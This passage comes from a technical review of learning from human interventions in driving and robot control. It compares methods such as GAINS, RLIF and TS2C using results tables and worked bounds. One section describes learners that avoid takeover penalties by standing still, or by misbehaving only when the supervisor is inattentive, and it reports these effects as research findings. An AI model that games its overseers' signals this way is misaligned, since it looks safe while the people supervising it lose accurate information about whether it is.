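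| Cost learned from expert actions only | 381 | 84% | 56.3% | 40.1% | 50.0% | 45.3% |

At the intersection, where the car had to turn left across traffic, LfDI did not complete more turns than the other methods. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the simulator limits what any policy can achieve there, because the other cars sometimes crash into each other and block the road. LfDI had the lowest failure rate, but it was only about one standard deviation below that of Expert Intervention Learning.

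The highway result is much stronger, although LfDI drove about 5% slower than human-gated DAgger. LfDI also had more data to learn from there, with over 2,200 takeovers, more than in any other test. Some of its advantage came from extra drives without a supervisor, in which every crash automatically received a rating of 4. Without those drives, the failure rate rose from 34% to 50%. Such drives are easy to run in a simulator but would be unacceptable on a road. The supervisor's ratings also mattered, because failures rose to 58% when training used the delay the supervisor was asked to aim for instead of the delay the supervisor reported.

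### The same mistake, judged differently

People's delay in taking over varies, so it can't be corrected simply by shifting every takeover back by the same amount. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recorded 100 failures of a robot arm and asked two operators to watch each video five times and mark when they would step in. More than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second. For the less consistent operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds, in which time a car moving at 20 metres per second travels over 66 metres.

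The same action in the same state may bring a penalty on one occasion and none on another. An ordinary Q-value averages these outcomes. The GAINS learner instead estimates the whole distribution of returns. To choose cautiously, it samples several actions from its policy, averages the worse part of each action's distribution, and takes the action with the highest average.

Suppose merging into a tight gap returns 9 half the time and 1 the other half, depending on whether the supervisor steps in, while waiting for a larger gap always returns 4.5. The tight gap has the higher average return, 5, but its average over the worst 70% of outcomes is (0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 9)/0.7, or about 3.3. A learner that maximizes the average over the worst 70% therefore waits.

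Zhang and colleagues tested GAINS only on robot arms. In a simulated task of arranging boxes, it succeeded in 94% of trials, and its final policy caused no safety violations. When they replaced the cautious choice with ordinary sampling, success fell by 13.4% and total violations during training rose by 28. In two easier tasks, a method that mainly imitates good actions did about as well as GAINS, probably because a trained program supplied reliable corrections and people decided only when to step in.

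More data doesn't necessarily fix inconsistent guidance. Spencer and colleagues trained learners in a car-racing game with an automated expert that often gave very different scores to states that looked alike. Expert Intervention Learning and human-gated DAgger both improved quickly at first, then plateaued, which the researchers attribute to the inconsistent scores.

### Forty-three drivers and a car that adapts

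Drivers of ordinary cars also override their assistance systems, usually because they want a different speed rather than because they are in danger. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) treats these interventions as feedback that drivers don't have to put into words. The system controls only the car's speed, which it adjusts separately for each part of a route because earlier research found that drivers intervene consistently at particular bends but not at every similar bend.

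The system corrects for lateness by extending each pedal intervention backwards by half its length, up to three seconds. If the driver presses the accelerator from the 100-metre to the 140-metre mark, the adjustment starts at 80 metres. Because people also tend to overreact, the new speed is the average of the system's and the driver's. If the system drives at 60 km/h and the driver accelerates to 80, the next drive uses 70. If the driver again accelerates to 80, the one after that uses 75.

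The researchers tested this with 43 regular users of driver assistance in a simulator on a moving platform. Each participant drove a 4.5-kilometre country road first with the ordinary system and then with the adaptive one:

| Measure (Schwager and colleagues) | Ordinary system | Adaptive system |
|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with speed (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 4.14 |
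| Share of time using the pedals | 22.3% | 12.0% |
| Share of time with any intervention | 54.7% | 23.0% |

The differences are statistically significant, but everyone drove with the adaptive system second, so practice may explain some of them. The pedal figures are the cleaner comparison, because the last row also counts changes to the set speed and, for the adaptive system, leaves out changes carried over from earlier drives.

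The adaptive system also learned from accidental interventions, and affected drivers found the changes difficult and irritating to undo. Schwager and colleagues propose classifying the reason for each intervention and learning only from those a driver repeats over several drives. That would filter out accidental interventions and those caused by a passing mood, but not a consistent preference for driving too fast. The ordinary system never exceeded the speed limit, whereas the adaptive one could if the driver had previously pushed it to do so.

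### Learning from the moment of takeover

A supervisor may intervene at the right time but take the wrong action. HACO, PVP and human-gated DAgger all treat the supervisor's action as better than the learner's, so they train the learner to favor even a bad correction. Reward inference can similarly mistake a demonstrator's consistent faults for preferences.

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) observe in *RLIF* that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. Their example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that copies this learns to brake hard at the last moment instead of learning to avoid getting so close. In RLIF, the step that leads to a takeover receives a reward of −1 and every other step receives 0. The supervisor's driving goes into the training data, but the learner is not trained to imitate it.

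Ordinary Q-learning spreads RLIF's penalty back to earlier decisions. With γ = 0.99, a decision that inevitably leads to a takeover ten steps later has a value of about −0.90, while one that avoids the takeover has a value of 0. PVP's labels alone would not penalise that earlier decision. RLIF's penalty can reach a steering error that the supervisor noticed a second late, though the learner may need many drives to learn which of the ten decisions caused the takeover.

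Luo and colleagues tested RLIF on simulated robots with experts of different quality. These are the results with the worst expert in each task, on a scale where 100 is the score of a very good policy:

| Task (Luo and colleagues) | Expert | RLIF | RLIF, takeovers at random | Human-gated DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen | About 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Two-legged walking | About 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
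| One-legged hopping | About 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

With the best walking expert, one version of human-gated DAgger scored 113 and RLIF scored 109, so imitation is a reasonable choice when the expert is good.

The simulated experts acted badly, but they chose well when to take over because they used a separate value function, which could be much better than their own behaviour. When Luo and colleagues made that value function worse, RLIF's results got worse too.

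The theory depends on the same separation between how well the expert acts and how well the expert judges. Suppose the best possible return is 100, the expert's own policy earns 60, and the policy behind the expert's judgement earns 90. Apart from an error term that both methods share, imitation could in theory fall up to 40 points short of the best return, but RLIF only up to 10. A passenger who drives poorly but can reliably tell when someone else is driving too close could therefore help train a car, while one who is bad at both would not help much.

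RLIF was not tested on driving in this work. With RLIF and a human operator, a real robot arm learned in 20 minutes to insert a peg with 100% success. But when Zhang and colleagues tested RLIF on inserting a USB plug, it did poorly. They think this was because the operator's view was blocked and the takeovers came late or at the wrong time.

### Letting a value estimate decide who drives

*Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) addresses the opposite fault, a teacher who steps in when nothing is wrong. Suppose the learner wants to overtake a slow vehicle and a timid teacher always stays behind it. EGPO blocks actions that the teacher would rarely choose, so the car never overtakes and the learner can't learn that overtaking works.

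Their method, Teacher-Student Shared Control (TS2C), compares expected returns instead. The teacher takes over if

V_T(s) − Q_T(s, a) > ε

where V_T(s) is the return the teacher expects from driving itself, and Q_T(s, a) is the return if the car carries out the learner's action a and the teacher drives from then on. If following is worth 50 and overtaking 55, the learner may overtake. If moving closer to the vehicle ahead is worth 49.5 and ε = 0.1, the teacher takes over. The teacher also takes over when several separately trained value networks disagree strongly, which suggests that the state is unfamiliar.

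Xue and colleagues trained learners in MetaDrive with good, mediocre and poor teachers taken from different stages of an ordinary training run. The TS2C learner performed similarly with all three teachers within 200,000 steps, while learners trained with EGPO did much worse with the two weaker ones. TS2C also had fewer crashes and road departures during training.

Q_T is calculated as if the teacher will finish the manoeuvre, so if the teacher can't overtake, the start of a good overtaking manoeuvre may be rated as dangerous. TS2C also needs a task reward, and if that reward penalises crashes too lightly, the guard will permit them.

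The safety guarantee also loosens as the learner surpasses its teacher. It limits the expected discounted number of violations during training to the teacher's number plus

(1 − β)ε/(η(1 − γ)) + (J − J_T)/η

Here β is roughly the share of driving the teacher does, η is the penalty for a violation, J is the return during training and J_T is the teacher's return. With β = 0.2, ε = 0.1, η = 5 and γ = 0.99, the first term is 1.6. If learner and teacher together earn 20 points more than the teacher alone, the second term adds 4, so the bound allows up to 5.6 more violations than the teacher would commit.

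SafeHIL-RL is a driving method designed for unreliable human guidance. *ParkingWorld* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as safety-aware shared control that combines a guidance curriculum with changing potential fields. Such fields, which are unrelated to the potentials used in reward shaping, usually assign a high risk to positions near obstacles. SafeHIL-RL defines them in coordinates that follow the road. This check could in principle catch a person who steers towards a car in the next lane, whereas RLIF would allow the action but not imitate it. The check can only respond to hazards that the field includes.

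### Avoiding takeovers without becoming safe

A learner penalized for takeovers can easily avoid them by standing still. HACO's car stayed at its starting point when every takeover had the same fixed penalty. RLIF's reward has the same weakness in theory, because a stationary car gets 0, the highest possible return, if nobody takes over. RLIF therefore works only if the supervisor also takes over when the car makes no progress. Luo and colleagues' simulated experts did this because their value function scored standing still badly, but a safety driver whose job is to prevent crashes might not intervene.

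A milder form of the problem appeared in the box-arranging task. When Zhang and colleagues removed the part of GAINS that lets rare successes strongly affect learning, the robot became cautious without learning to finish the task. Safety violations fell, but success also fell by 30.7%.

The usual remedy is to penalize inaction. GAINS gives 10 points for success and, on real robots, subtracts 0.05 for every step, so 20 idle steps lose as many points as one takeover. TS2C keeps the task reward. Zhu and colleagues tell supervisors to treat a substantial slowdown or a missed opportunity as a significant mistake, but warn that setting the learned costs too high makes a policy overly conservative.

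None of these measures helps with dangers that the supervisor doesn't notice. A learner that follows too closely only when the supervisor is inattentive receives no penalty, and supervisors also take over less often as they come to trust the learner. A falling takeover rate is therefore weak evidence of safety without a separate count of crashes and near misses.

### Learners that never practise recovery

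A supervisor who always steps in early keeps the learner out of the states where it would need to rescue itself. Xue and colleagues show how far apart practice and independent driving can be. The difference between the states the car visits under guard and those the learner would visit alone is at most

βγ/(1 − γ) × D

where D is the average difference between the teacher's and the learner's action probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 2. With β = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and D = 0.05, the bound is about 0.5, which means that the learner could spend up to a quarter of its time in different states once the teacher is gone. With β = 0.01, this falls to 2.5%. TS2C therefore also penalises the step before each takeover, so that the learner needs the teacher less and less.

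The experimental evidence is mixed. Yan and colleagues' merging policy crashed often without its expert, though the cause is unclear. Peng and colleagues, however, report that EGPO was safe in both training and tests. Spencer and colleagues varied the supervisor's tolerance in a simulated driving task. A supervisor who intervened too readily slowed learning by preventing informative mistakes, and one who rarely intervened taught the learner almost nothing. The best results came from a supervisor between these extremes.

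A learner can have accidents in a simulator and learn from them. Yu and colleagues let a simulated car fail at parking, then return it to the start of the attempt or to the last point where a person handed back control. The person corrects the manoeuvre from there, with as many tries as necessary. The program stores the failed attempt and the successful correction together as examples for the learner. Yu and colleagues also tested the system on a physical vehicle, although the training method depends on being able to undo a collision.

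Real robots need more limited freedom. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm with automated helpers that could take over from the learner. Reliable helpers can deprive the learner of practice, so the system regularly bars them from stepping in for a period, though a person still can. The period grows after several successes in a row and shrinks if the arm strays too far or a safety stop occurs. Across five tasks, the final policies succeeded in 89.7% of trials, compared with 83.7% for the best alternatives. A driving instructor could similarly let a learner correct a small drift on an empty road, but not beside a lorry.
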